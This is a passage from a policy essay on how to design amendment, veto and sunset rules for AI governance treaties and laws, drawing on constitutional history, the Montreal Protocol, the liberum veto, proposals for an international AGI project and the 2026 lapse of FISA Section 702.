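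They estimated how much each feature of the amendment procedure, such as the number of bodies that had to agree, affected the chance of an amendment in a given year. They then scored how easy each constitution was to amend based on its procedure alone, holding everything else at the average. They could not just count amendments, because the upheavals that lead to amendments also lead to new constitutions. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder.

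That difference is huge, but it is a correlation. The estimates control for wars, coups, wealth and ethnic divisions, but trust among politicians may lead countries both to choose flexible procedures and to keep their constitutions. Norway is the usual example of flexibility. Its constitution turned 200 in 2014, and The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that Ginsburg and Melton put its survival down mainly to how easy it is to change.

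However, a constitution that survives has not necessarily restrained anybody. Elkins and colleagues explain their result by imagining a leader who wants to exceed a constitutional limit and can either amend the constitution or replace it. If amendment is easy, he will amend it, and the constitution survives. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia lifted their own term limits by amendment. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela faced too much opposition in the legislature to do that, so they had new constitutions written. The first three constitutions count as surviving in the data and the other two do not, but the term limit failed to hold in all five countries. The finding is good evidence that flexibility lets people correct rules without replacing the whole constitution, but it is not evidence that flexible rules restrain leaders.

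How much flexibility a constitution needs depends partly on how fast its surroundings change. Elkins and colleagues note that Germany's constitution of 1871 devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs. An AI treaty written today will probably also contain a few articles about current technology, and they may look outdated within five years.

### Does the written rule matter?

Two of the three scholars later came to doubt that the written amendment rule has much effect. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton argue that a better predictor of constitutional change is a country's "amendment culture", meaning people's shared attitudes about whether amending the constitution is desirable, whatever the subject. Across 790 constitutions, no feature of the formal procedure had a statistically significant effect on how often people amended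 the text. Nobody has surveyed attitudes to amendment around the world, so Ginsburg and Melton used the rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution as a stand-in. Countries with no previous constitution scored zero.

If they are right, drafters are wasting their time on amendment thresholds. But their stand-in for culture has a serious problem. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* points out that the American score comes from the Articles of Confederation, which required every state to agree to an amendment and were never amended. The score may therefore reflect the effect of one very strict rule in the 1780s rather than a culture of leaving the constitution alone.

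*The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016), a review of this research, objects that a single number cannot capture culture, but agrees that context changes what a procedure does. Greece requires a general election between two parliamentary votes on an amendment to give the public a say, but Greeks vote on the parties' general programmes, and amendments play almost no part in the campaign. In Britain, which has no entrenched constitution, politicians still hold back from changing constitutional arrangements.

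In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2021), the political scientist George Tsebelis argues that written amendment rules affect how often constitutions are amended. He argues that controlling for the previous amendment rate hides this effect, and he thinks that including dictatorships also obscures it because their leaders can ignore the constitution. He scored 94 democracies by adding up the majorities that an amendment needs. Greece scores 1.1, for instance, because one parliament must approve an amendment by three fifths and the next by half. Democracies one standard deviation more rigid on this measure amended their constitutions a third of a standard deviation less often.

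The effect is real but modest. A correlation of that size leaves about nine tenths of the variation unexplained. Tsebelis adds that a flexible rule permits amendments without causing them, so countries with rigid rules all amend rarely, while those with flexible rules differ a lot. That seems right, and it matters for the procedural reply to the frozen-rules objection, because drafters can make correction legally easy and still find that nobody corrects anything unless some other device requires them to consider changes.

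### The Articles of Confederation

The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, came into force in 1781 and gave Congress no power to tax. That year Congress asked the states to let it collect a 5% duty on imports, mainly to pay its war debts, but the plan failed because Rhode Island refused. A second attempt failed because New York would not accept the terms. Unanimity among thirteen states is hard to reach even without ill will. If each state would independently accept a sound amendment with probability 0.9, the chance that all thirteen accept it is only 25%, while the chance that at least nine do is 99%.

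In 1787 delegates from every state except Rhode Island met in Philadelphia to revise the Articles and wrote a new constitution instead. It would take effect among the states that ratified it once nine had done so, which ignored the Articles' unanimity rule. New Hampshire became the ninth in June 1788. Rhode Island held out until 1790 and ratified after the other states threatened it with a trade embargo. Under the Articles it could have blocked any amendment, but that veto gave it little power once the other states stopped following the old procedure.

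Most people are glad the founders went around the amendment rule in the Articles of Confederation, but that makes the Articles a poor model for binding anyone. Breaking a procedure is a useful warning sign only if people with good reasons for change can follow the procedure. When reformers and usurpers both have to go around it, onlookers can't tell them apart by their methods. The founders at least needed ratifying conventions in nine states. A government or company with a capability advantage might go around an impossible amendment rule with much less help, and could truthfully say that the legal route was hopeless.

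### Different thresholds for different provisions

Drafters can make some provisions harder to change than others. In *Tiered Constitutional Design*, Dixon and Landau (2018) recommend making most provisions fairly easy to change and protecting a small core with a harder procedure. They think this is much better than a medium level of difficulty throughout, which hinders routine updates and still leaves the core exposed. Tiered rules are already common. Some constitutions contain "eternity clauses" that nobody may amend. In California, citizens can put a constitutional amendment on the ballot with signatures equal to 8% of the votes cast for governor, but a "revision", a more fundamental change, can reach the ballot only if two thirds of the legislature agree.

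The nine-voter table implies that some changes should require more votes than others. Suppose that wrongly loosening a computing threshold is five times as bad as failing to fix one, and that wrongly changing who has a vote is a hundred times as bad as missing a good reform of the voting system. Then changing the computing threshold should require six votes, and changing the voting rule should require eight. Requiring eight votes for both would block more than half of the sound corrections to the computing threshold.

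*Variation of amendment procedures within one constitution*, ConstitutionNet's guide for people who draft constitutions, says that the question of which provisions deserve the higher tier can hardly be answered in the abstract. Dixon and Landau write that existing tiers sometimes protect the wrong things, use wording that a would-be autocrat can easily get around, or make the top tier too weak to stop anyone. They find that enforcement is often imperfect and describe tiers as a speed bump.

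Every tier also creates a boundary that people will fight over. In 2009 opponents of California's ban on same-sex marriage argued that it was a revision, which would have made it invalid because the legislature had never approved it. The state's supreme court ruled that it was only an amendment, so the bare majority of voters who had supported it was enough. An AI developer that wants a looser limit will likewise call the change a technical update to avoid the harder procedure. Drafters can reduce such disputes by listing the protected provisions by number instead of protecting anything "fundamental", although a list may miss a workaround that a general phrase would cover.

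### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty under which countries phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is probably the most successful tiered design in international law. For chemicals already on its lists, the parties can change the limits at a regular meeting by an "adjustment". They must first seek consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries voting and the other countries voting. Six months after the formal notice goes out, the adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, without ratification by national parliaments.

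Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The boundary is easy to police, since a chemical is either on the list or not.

The parties soon strengthened the original treaty, which would only have halved the use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. A 1990 adjustment required a complete phase-out by 2000, and a 1992 adjustment moved the deadline for developed countries up to 1996. The parties have made their adjustments by consensus, without needing the two-thirds vote. The prospect of losing a vote probably helped them agree, because a government that could not block a decision had more reason to bargain over it.

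A party that dislikes an adjustment can still withdraw from the treaty on a year's notice, once it has been bound for four years. But members may not trade in the listed chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that leaves loses that trade with them. An AI treaty would also need to give countries a reason not to leave.

The comparison makes AI look easier to govern in one respect. Chemical companies were finding substitutes for the banned products, and those producing the substitutes stood to gain from a faster phase-out. It is less obvious who would profit from a lower limit on training compute. The structure still transfers well: a vote that binds everyone could change limits on things the treaty already covers, while controls on new kinds of activity would need fresh consent.

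### The draft superintelligence treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building an AI much smarter than people with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The book's website includes a draft treaty to prevent it. *Article XIV* of the draft, on revision, has two tiers:

- A majority of the treaty's Executive Council may change specific definitions and methods of implementation.
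- Changes to the main text, "fundamental" revisions to an article's purpose and changes to the voting procedures are amendments. At least a third of the parties must support considering one, and it then needs the acceptance of all parties, with no negative votes. If the Council recommends it, 90 days without a rejection count as acceptance.

The parties would also hold a conference every three years to review how the treaty is working. The article does not give the conference power to change the text by majority vote.

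The lower tier makes correction easy, perhaps too easy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, sets out a similar agreement in more detail. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and let the coalition change both thresholds after the agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have to agree to changes, so that the agreement can respond quickly, and their council would start with only the United States and China as members. Either could block a change, since a majority of two is both, but together the two countries with the most to gain from advanced AI could raise the limits without anyone else's consent. Article XIV does not make it harder for a council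 to loosen a definition than to tighten it.

The upper tier has the opposite problem. If a hundred states each have an independent 1% chance of objecting to a sound amendment, it passes 37% of the time, and with 190 states, 15% of the time. The 90-day rule should help a good deal, because a government that doesn't care can do nothing. But it does not help against a government that demands something in return for not using its veto, as Buchanan and Tullock would predict.

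Defenders of the veto can argue that the treaty's purpose is too important to leave to any majority, and that states are unlikely to join a treaty that others can rewrite over their objections. Both points have force, but the importance of the purpose is also a reason to allow correction. Scher and colleagues say that new ways of developing AI could make their agreement less effective. Suppose researchers find a route to superintelligence that needs little computing power, and the treaty then needs a new kind of control. By the drafters' account, failing to add it could be as deadly as repealing the treaty. When the two mistakes are about equally bad, the recommended threshold in the nine-voter table is six votes, well short of unanimity.

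So the draft does make it too hard to correct mistakes in the structure of the rules, like the one the EU nearly made with general-purpose models. Amendments could follow the same principle as definitions, which should be easier to tighten than to loosen. An amendment that adds or tightens a control could bind everyone after a two-thirds vote on the Montreal pattern, provided the two thirds included the Council members, since a control that the leading AI states reject would not work anyway. Weakening a control, including by changing a definition, could require something like seven eighths of all parties. Requiring unanimity would be a mistake even there, because Scher and colleagues intend the halt to last only until people can develop superintelligence safely, and under Article XIV one objecting state could keep the ban in force after that.

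## Dividing the power to block a change

A voting threshold in a single body fails once one actor controls enough seats to meet it. The traditional remedy is to require the consent of several bodies. If a change needs seven votes out of nine, its backers can ignore the two members who dislike it most, but if it needs the consent of a legislature, a court and a regulator, any one of them can block it.

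Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, illustrates the difference with a parliament of five parties that each hold a fifth of the seats. If any three parties can combine to pass a law, no party is indispensable. If only one stable coalition of three parties passes laws, each of its members has a veto. Much less can change in the second case, although a law still needs the same number of votes.

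### What another veto adds

Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for anyone whose agreement is necessary for a change. Suppose the current limit on training compute is 10, in some unit, and each body accepts any new limit that is closer to its own favourite than 10 is:

- Body A favours 6, so it accepts anything from 2 to 10.
- Body B favours 7, so it accepts anything from 4 to 10.
- Body C favours 9, so it accepts anything from 8 to 10.
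- Body D favours 12, so it accepts anything from 10 to 14.

If A decides alone, the limit can move anywhere from 2 to 10. If B must agree too, the range is 4 to 10, and with C it is 8 to 10. If D also has a veto, the limit cannot move. The range shrinks as bodies join, and shrinks faster when their aims are far apart. But a fifth body that favoured 8 would make no difference to A and C, because it would accept everything they both accept. Tsebelis says the others "absorb" such a player.

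None of this depends on whether 10 is a good limit. Tsebelis points out that people should welcome the vetoes that protect the current rule only if they like that rule. He also warns that when a political system can't change its policies, its government or whole regime may fall, or judges and officials may start making law themselves.

Removing vetoes can have large effects. Until the late 1980s, any member government could in practice veto European legislation. The Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, let ministers pass much of it by qualified majority. Hundreds of new laws followed, and about five years later Europe completed its single market.

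### Four bodies and one powerful actor

Suppose a change needs the consent of four independent bodies. Like the nine voters in the earlier example, each approves a sound correction with probability 0.8 and a harmful change with probability 0.3. All four approve 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the corrections and 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, of the harmful changes. A single body of nine voters that requires seven votes does better on both counts, passing 74% of corrections and 0.4% of harmful changes.

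The case for dividing the power rests on what happens when somebody tries to capture it. An actor who wins seven seats on the nine-member body can pass anything. An actor who wins three of the four bodies still has to persuade the fourth. The table assumes that the bodies it controls always approve harmful changes that benefit it and always reject corrections that restrain it:

| Bodies the actor controls | Harmful changes that pass | Corrections that pass |
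|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 41% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 9% | 0% |
| 3 | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% |

If one actor controls three of the bodies, a harmful change needs only the fourth body's approval and passes 30% of the time, about 37 times as often as when all four are independent. If the fourth body judged each attempt afresh, the actor would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The last column is just as worrying for the procedural reply, because an actor that controls only one body can stop anyone from improving a safeguard, even though it needs all four to be sure of removing one.

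### When one party holds every veto

A new law in the United States normally needs the consent of the House, the Senate and the president. James Madison expected the people in each branch to guard its powers against the others. In the 2006 article *Separation of Parties, Not Powers*, the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that politicians are mostly loyal to their party instead, so the branches check each other when different parties hold them and tend to cooperate when one party holds them all. One party has controlled the government more often than not since 1832, according to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*.

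In Tsebelis's theory, if American parties were perfectly disciplined, a party that held the House, the Senate and the presidency would be a single veto player. American parties are less disciplined than that. Democrats held all three in 1993 and 1994, but President Clinton's health plan still fell apart in congressional committees. In *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, Elinson (2023) argues that scholars who focus on fights between parties underestimate the constitutional importance of fights inside them.

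Tsebelis adds that the Senate's 60-vote rule for ending debate usually gives the opposition a veto even under a united government. He thinks this explains why the political scientist David Mayhew found no significant difference in the number of major laws passed under united and divided governments. If so, some of the protection that Americans credit to the separation of powers comes from a supermajority rule within the Senate. Separation of powers and supermajority rules work best together, since a body is harder to capture when a bare majority of its members is not enough.

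Drafters who want four vetoes to stay separate should therefore check whether one election, appointment power or budget could give one actor control of several of them. Staggered terms and different electorates help, as does giving a veto to people whose careers don't depend on the actor they check. Dissent within a party is a less reliable protection in the coup scenarios that Davidson and colleagues describe, because loyal AI systems would replace many of the people who might dissent.

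### The Polish parliament

The Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth gave every member of parliament a veto, which is about as far as the power to block can be taken. Deputies had long aimed for unanimity, but usually reached it by wearing down objectors until they fell silent. In 1652 a single deputy refused to let parliament sit beyond its time limit, and parliament respected his objection. In 1669 a deputy used this right, the liberum veto, to end a parliament early. All the laws of a session took effect together at its end, so one objection could block everything the deputies had agreed.

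The nobles had a serious reason for putting up with this. The king handed out valuable offices and could use them to buy a majority, so they came to believe that a lone objector might be the last honest defender of their liberty. The historian Zielińska, in *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej* ("How the liberum veto got out of hand in the Commonwealth"), gives these figures:

| King | Parliaments | Broken up |
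|---|---|---|
| Sigismund III (1587–1632) | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Władysław IV (1632–1648) | 15 | 3 (20%) |
| John Casimir (1648–1668) | 20 | 7 (35%) |
| Michael (1669–1673) | 6 | 4 (67%) |
| John III (1674–1696) | 12 | 6 (50%) |

Under Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763, only one parliament passed any laws. By one count, the veto caused 32 of the 53 parliamentary failures between 1573 and 1763. In the early reigns, a parliament broke up only if its opponents had substantial numbers.

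The nobles had worried that a king could bribe a majority, but the veto made it possible to block decisions by bribing one person. Historians attribute eleven of the 28 disruptions between 1697 and 1763 to Russia, and seven each to Prussia and France. Zielińska writes that when Polish leaders planned to abolish the veto in the 1740s, Russia and Prussia threatened war.

Even so, an objector without powerful patrons had no chance of holding out, according to the historian Mindaugas Šapoka in ldkistorija.lt's *Liberum veto*. The majority could pretend not to hear him. If he left the hall after objecting, they searched the city for him and sometimes put guards on the gates to stop him leaving. Parliaments could also meet as a "confederation", which decided by majority vote, and one of these abolished the veto in 1791. Šapoka doubts that abolishing it earlier would have saved the state, which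 its neighbours had finished partitioning by 1795. Local assemblies took the most urgent decisions when parliament failed, and nobody could be sure that the nobility would carry out the laws parliament passed. The figures are good evidence that universal vetoes paralysed parliament, but much weaker evidence that they destroyed the country.

### The joint-decision trap

Vetoes can also do damage when nobody is taking bribes. The German political scientist Scharpf (1988), in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, studied areas of policy that the West German federal government shared with the states, and compared them with the European Community, the forerunner of the EU. He traced their poor results to two conditions:

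1. Central decisions depend directly on the agreement of the member governments.
2. That agreement must be unanimous or nearly so.

Economists had praised unanimity because nobody agrees to a deal that makes them worse off. Scharpf objects that this holds only for the first deal. If governments fail to agree before they have a common policy, each remains free to go its own way. Once they have one, it stays in force unless they all agree to change it, so a single government that still prefers it can keep it in place even as changing circumstances make it fit less and less well.

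His main European example is farm policy. The Community kept food prices far above world levels, which encouraged farmers to produce huge surpluses. Consumers paid the high prices and also the taxes used to buy, store and get rid of the surplus, yet small farmers still did not earn a decent living. West Germany had insisted on the high prices even though it paid more into the budget than it got back. It badly underestimated how the costs would grow, and by the time it realized this, unanimity stood in the way of reform.

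The farm policy did change somewhat in 1984, because the Community was running out of money. Raising the levy that financed the Community also required unanimity, so the two big net contributors, Britain and West Germany, had some leverage and got a milk quota, though a fairly lax one. The unanimity rule had protected the farm policy for years, but now it put pressure on the policy because, without an agreement, the surpluses would continue and the budget would not grow to pay for them.

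Scharpf also says that members often have to give up the right to act alone to make a common policy work. If they then can't agree, nobody can deal with the problem. Countries that had promised by treaty to leave the regulation of advanced AI to a joint council could end up in this position when a new danger appeared.

The trap is also hard to leave, because changing the decision rule usually requires consent from the same parties. *No exit from the joint decision trap?* (Scharpf, 2005) reports that a German commission began work on constitutional reform in 2003 and failed to agree. Germany did pass a reform in 2006, after its two largest parties had formed a government together.

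### Vetoes with a direction

A unanimity rule protects whatever outcome applies when the parties fail to agree, so drafters can decide what it protects by setting that default. They can also make a veto directional, so that a few bodies can tighten a safeguard but many must agree to loosen it.

Suppose any two of the four bodies can tighten a safeguard, but all four must agree to loosen it. Harmful loosening is as hard as before, but sound tightening now passes 97% of the time when the bodies are independent, 90% when the powerful actor controls one of them, and 64% when it controls two. Under the old rule, the last two figures were zero because one captured body could block any change.

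The drawback is that mistaken tightening passes 35% of the time, and even a sound proposal to undo it later has only a 41% chance of passing. Over the years the rules would become stricter than they should be. If three bodies must approve tightening, the pass rate for mistaken tightening falls to 8%. The rate for sound tightening falls to 82%, or to 51% when the actor controls one body. That seems a better compromise, unless the actor is likely to capture two bodies, which would let it block all tightening.

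Permanent members of the UN Security Council can normally use their veto to stop sanctions. Resolution 2231, which lifted sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, let them use it to restore sanctions instead. If a party to the deal reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China denied that this was valid, so although the procedure settled what the Council's rules required, it did not settle how every country would act.

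A more basic objection is that "tighter" can be ambiguous when a safeguard is also a source of power. Suppose only an international project is licensed to train the most powerful models, and everyone else must stay below a computing threshold. Lowering the threshold looks like a tightening because it forbids more, but it also widens the monopoly of whoever runs the project. Secrecy rules have the same problem, because rules that protect a model from theft can also prevent auditors from scrutinising its owner.

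A partial answer is to consider whom the change restrains. A change could count as tightening only if it limits the people who control the strongest systems at least as much as everyone else and takes away nobody's vote or access. Any other change, including a package that combines tightening with other changes, would need the larger number of consents. Someone would still have to classify each change, and people who want to control the outcome would also have reason to try to control whoever does the classifying.

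### A design for shared control of AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill combines several of these devices in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He proposes that a group of mostly democratic countries build artificial general intelligence together, and that members ban the most advanced training runs outside the project. He modelled it on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The core idea, described in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to let the United States run the project day to day and give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions. MacAskill offers it as an interim arrangement and expects many of the details to be wrong.

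Countries would vote in proportion to their shares in the project. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and all countries in good standing 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes. An ordinary decision would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. A major decision, such as releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or fixing what values it should have, would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

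This gives both sides a veto. No major decision can pass without the United States, because everyone else together has at most 48% of the votes, and any four of the other founders can stop the United States. If the nine founders judged independently, they would do as well as the nine voters with a threshold of six, passing 91% of sound proposals and 2.5% of harmful ones. But five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) are close intelligence partners, and according to Tsebelis's theory, vetoes count for less when their holders want the same things. If those five vote together, they need only one more vote from Germany, Japan, the Netherlands or South Korea. These four countries make chips or chipmaking equipment, and they can block a decision the five support only if all four oppose it.

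The plain-English treaty in MacAskill's appendix is weaker than this. It requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions, including amendments, but omits the condition about founders. It also doesn't say how to count the votes on shares that companies hold. If nobody counts them and companies buy the whole 23%, the United States has 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, which is just enough to amend the treaty alone. The condition about founders provides most of the protection in this design, so it belongs in the treaty, including the clause on amendments.

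Because enforcement is on the list of major decisions, the United States could block enforcement against itself. The list omits the computing threshold for training outside the project and permission to exceed it, so as written, the United States could probably lower the threshold for everyone and then approve an American company's run. MacAskill has a good reason for wanting the project to have a monopoly, since a developer without rivals can slow down at dangerous moments. But the monopoly makes the ban on larger training runs outside the project a source of power as well as a safeguard, so tightening or loosening it should require the founders' consent.

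In addition to votes, MacAskill proposes two measures to guard against the United States taking full control after the project succeeds. The project would spread its data centres across the founding countries, with half of the computing power in the United States, and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. If technically feasible, it would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require six of the nine to agree. If one founder is enough to use the kill switches, each government would have a veto over running the machines, while unlocking the weights would take six.

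The switch has the same weakness as the Polish veto, because a rival state that wanted to stall the project would need to bribe, threaten or hack only one of nine governments. If each founder independently had a 5% chance per year of shutting things down for a bad reason, the project would face a 37% chance of at least one such shutdown each year. Requiring two founders to act together would cut that to 7%, and the others could still stop the United States. A reasonable compromise might let one founder impose a pause of a few days and require a second to extend it.

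Splitting the weights is safer against a single bad government, but it protects them best while they are in storage. To run a model, the project has to unlock it on computers, and whoever controls the building might then be able to copy it. The switches work only if the host country can't disconnect them first. Having inspectors from other founders inside the American data centres would help with both problems, but the draft treaty does not mention such inspections.

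## Sunset clauses: rules that expire unless renewed

A sunset clause ends a rule or power on a set date unless its supporters have the votes to renew it. Until then, opponents need the votes to repeal it. A veto that could keep the rule in place by blocking repeal can therefore end it at expiry by blocking renewal.

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, writes that temporary and permanent laws differ only in whether they lapse or continue by default, but that the difference is large because it is so hard to get anything through a legislature. American lawmakers used temporary laws before independence, and by the mid-1770s most colonial legislatures had a standing committee that reported on which ones to renew.

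A complete clause settles five matters:

- What expires. This can be a whole law, one power within it or an agency. The clause also has to cover licences and court orders that officials issued before the date, which may run on for months.
- Who renews it. Usually a legislature does, but some clauses leave renewal to the person who holds the power.
- By what vote, and for how long. Renewal can start another term or make the rule permanent.
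- On what evidence. The clause can require a named body to evaluate the rule against criteria that the legislature fixed at the start.
- What applies if nobody acts. Usually the earlier law returns, but drafters can write a different fallback.

Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, recommends sunset clauses for AI laws but admits that they often work less well in practice than in theory. Legislators win over doubters by promising an honest review later. By then the politics have shifted, or the review omits something critical, and the temporary law becomes permanent. A vague clause also leaves companies unsure whether to adapt to a law that may soon expire.

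### Expiring powers and expiring restraints

The effect of a sunset clause depends mainly on whether it applies to a power or a restraint, because failing to renew a power takes it away, while failing to renew a restraint frees the people it restrained.

Gersen mentions two American examples. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years, and in 2004 it let the ban lapse despite proposals to make it permanent. Congress also granted temporary surveillance powers after the attacks of September 2001, and in March 2006, after an intense debate and a three-month stopgap, it renewed most of them. Two cases prove little, but it isn't surprising that the restraint lapsed and most of the powers survived. A government will work hard to keep a power it holds, while the people who benefit from a restraint are often scattered and busy with other things.

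The US Constitution uses expiry to check power by barring Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued that this would force legislators to vote on the army in front of their constituents, and that the opposition would raise the alarm if the majority went too far. In the First Congress, Elbridge Gerry supported an end date on an import tax for a related reason, arguing that without one the president or a single house could block its repeal.

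Gerry's point counts against putting an end date on a safeguard. Until that date, any body with a veto can block repeal, but once it arrives, any of them can end the safeguard by refusing to renew it. Suppose a sound limit on AI training lapses every two years unless the authorities renew it. The nine independent voters of the earlier example, with a threshold of six, would renew it 91% of the time, so it would survive five renewals about 64% of the time. If four independent bodies all had to agree, it would survive all five about 1% of the time, and if the developers controlled even one of the four, it would end at the first deadline. Requiring all four to agree is much safer for expiring powers, because four independent bodies would renew a harmful power only 0.8% of the time.

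Restraints go out of date. Frazier cites the American rule that truckers who stop on the roadside must set out warning triangles, which makes little sense for a driverless truck. Some unions want to keep the rule, and regulators have not approved warning lights as a substitute.

Drafters could add a strict fallback to a sunset clause to force a review without leaving developers unregulated. For example, detailed licensing rules for AI training might expire after three years, and if the legislature had not renewed or replaced them, a simple and fairly low cap on computing power would apply. Developers would then want the legislature to vote, and they are better than the public at getting legislators' attention. But a deadlocked legislature could leave the crude cap in force for years.

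Frazier also favors "sunrise" clauses, under which a law takes effect only once the regulator shows that it can enforce the law. He points to California's privacy agency, which fell behind its deadlines for writing rules. When a law restrains powerful actors, a sunrise clause has the same weakness as expiry, because a government that dislikes the restraint can keep the law from taking effect by leaving the regulator without staff.

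### Why a temporary rule can be easier to agree on

People may refuse a permanent rule that they want today because they may be unable to undo it later. In *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, Dziuda and Loeper (2010) worked out how this happens.

In their model, two players choose between two policies in each of a series of periods. The policy changes only if both agree, and otherwise the last one stays. Events keep shifting what each player wants. A player who ignored the future would simply vote for whichever policy she preferred that day. But today's policy is tomorrow's default, so she demands more from one policy than from the other. Tomorrow's default matters only if the two players disagree tomorrow, so her bias depends on what she expects to want in those cases. Her threshold for supporting the first policy is:

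c = δ × the average of (c′ − θ) × D

θ is how strongly she will favour the first policy next period, c′ is her threshold next period, and δ is the weight she gives the future. D is 1 if the two disagree next period and 0 if they agree. The threshold is zero in the last period because no periods follow it, so one can work backwards from there to find the earlier thresholds.

In a made-up example, hawks and doves are deciding on an emergency power. One year in ten is dangerous, and in a dangerous year the power is worth 2 to each side. In an ordinary year it is worth 1 to the hawks and −1 to the doves, so the hawks will never agree to repeal it. Suppose danger comes in the first of ten years. If the doves agree to a permanent power, they gain 2 that year and can expect to lose 0.7 in each of the next nine, for a total of −4.3. They therefore refuse, although both sides want the power that year.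 If the power lasts only a year, the doves agree and then decline to renew it when the danger passes, which leaves both sides better off than if the doves had refused.

Dziuda and Loeper prove that, under fairly mild conditions, an automatic sunset makes the players better off overall than a default that carries over. The published version, *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (2016), adds that negotiations can freeze completely even between players who want almost the same things, if they care enough about the future. Higher voting thresholds make this worse because they require more people to agree and give each of them more reason to hold out for a good default.

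This is an advantage for anyone who wants early rules for AI. Governments that would never sign a permanent limit might sign one for two years. But the model assumes that today's policy has no effect on who can vote tomorrow or on how many votes they have. A power over surveillance, the police or advanced AI can easily affect both.

The older argument for sunsets is that legislators learn between votes. Gersen thinks temporary laws suit newly recognised risks because they give legislators set occasions to bring in new information. But *Lasting Legislation* (Kysar 2011) argues that sunsets do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The record of individual clauses gives some support to both views.

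### When the holder of the power decides on renewal

Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president gives notice that it will continue. Jimmy Carter declared one over the Iran hostage crisis in November 1979, and his successors from both parties renewed it every year for more than four decades. Presidents have renewed dozens of others in the same way. Because the president both holds the emergency powers and decides whether to renew them, renewal takes little more than a letter.

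Congress originally kept the right to end an emergency by a vote of both houses, which the president could not veto. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not bypass the president in this way, and since then Congress has needed an ordinary law, which the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared to build a border wall. He vetoed the measure, and the House fell short of the two thirds it needed to override him. Those majorities would have been enough to stop him if renewal had required the consent of Congress. Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill that year to end emergencies after thirty days unless Congress approved them.

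Giving the decision to a legislature helps only while the legislature is independent. Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933, which was due to expire on 1 April 1937, let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. The German parliament, the Reichstag, had passed two narrower enabling acts in 1923, and both had lapsed within months. It passed the 1933 act by 444 votes to 94 with storm troopers in the hall, after the police had arrested or driven out the Communist deputies.

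Within four months, the cabinet had used its new power to ban every party except the Nazis. In January 1937 a Reichstag of Nazi deputies and their guests extended the act for four years, and in 1939 it did so again. Hitler issued the last extension himself in 1943.

A shorter term might have helped a little, but by March 1933 the government was already using violence against its opponents, and probably no expiry date would have stopped it. For drafters who still have a working legislature, the more useful lesson is that an expiring power should not extend to the membership, elections or security of the body that renews it, and that its term should be shorter than the time its holder would need to capture that body. If AI systems loyal to the holder did the work, capture might take much less than four months.

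### Section 702

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a good recent test of an expiring power. It lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American providers without a separate court order for each target. In the process they collect Americans' messages with those foreigners, which the FBI can search without a warrant. Congress enacted Section 702 in 2008 with an end date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

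The deadlines gave critics a regular chance to bargain. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) counts 56 changes in the 2024 renewal, which also wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures into law. FBI searches of Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024 and then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Supporters and critics disagree about how to interpret these numbers.

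In 2026 Congress missed its April deadline for renewing the surveillance authority and extended it by ten days. Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026) reports that the House passed a three-year renewal on 29 April by 235 votes to 191. The Senate declined to take it up and instead passed another extension, of about six weeks, according to The Washington Times (2026). Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for his loyalty, as acting head of the intelligence agencies. Democrats who had long supported the programme refused to renew it while Pulte was due to run it. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that the House rejected a further short extension on 11 June by 198 votes to 218. The authority expired the next day, the first lapse since 2008.

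Here the clause worked much as Hamilton had hoped. Legislators reconsidered a power because of who was about to hold it. If Section 702 had been permanent, its opponents would have had to pass a repeal through both houses and overcome a presidential veto, which they had no chance of doing.

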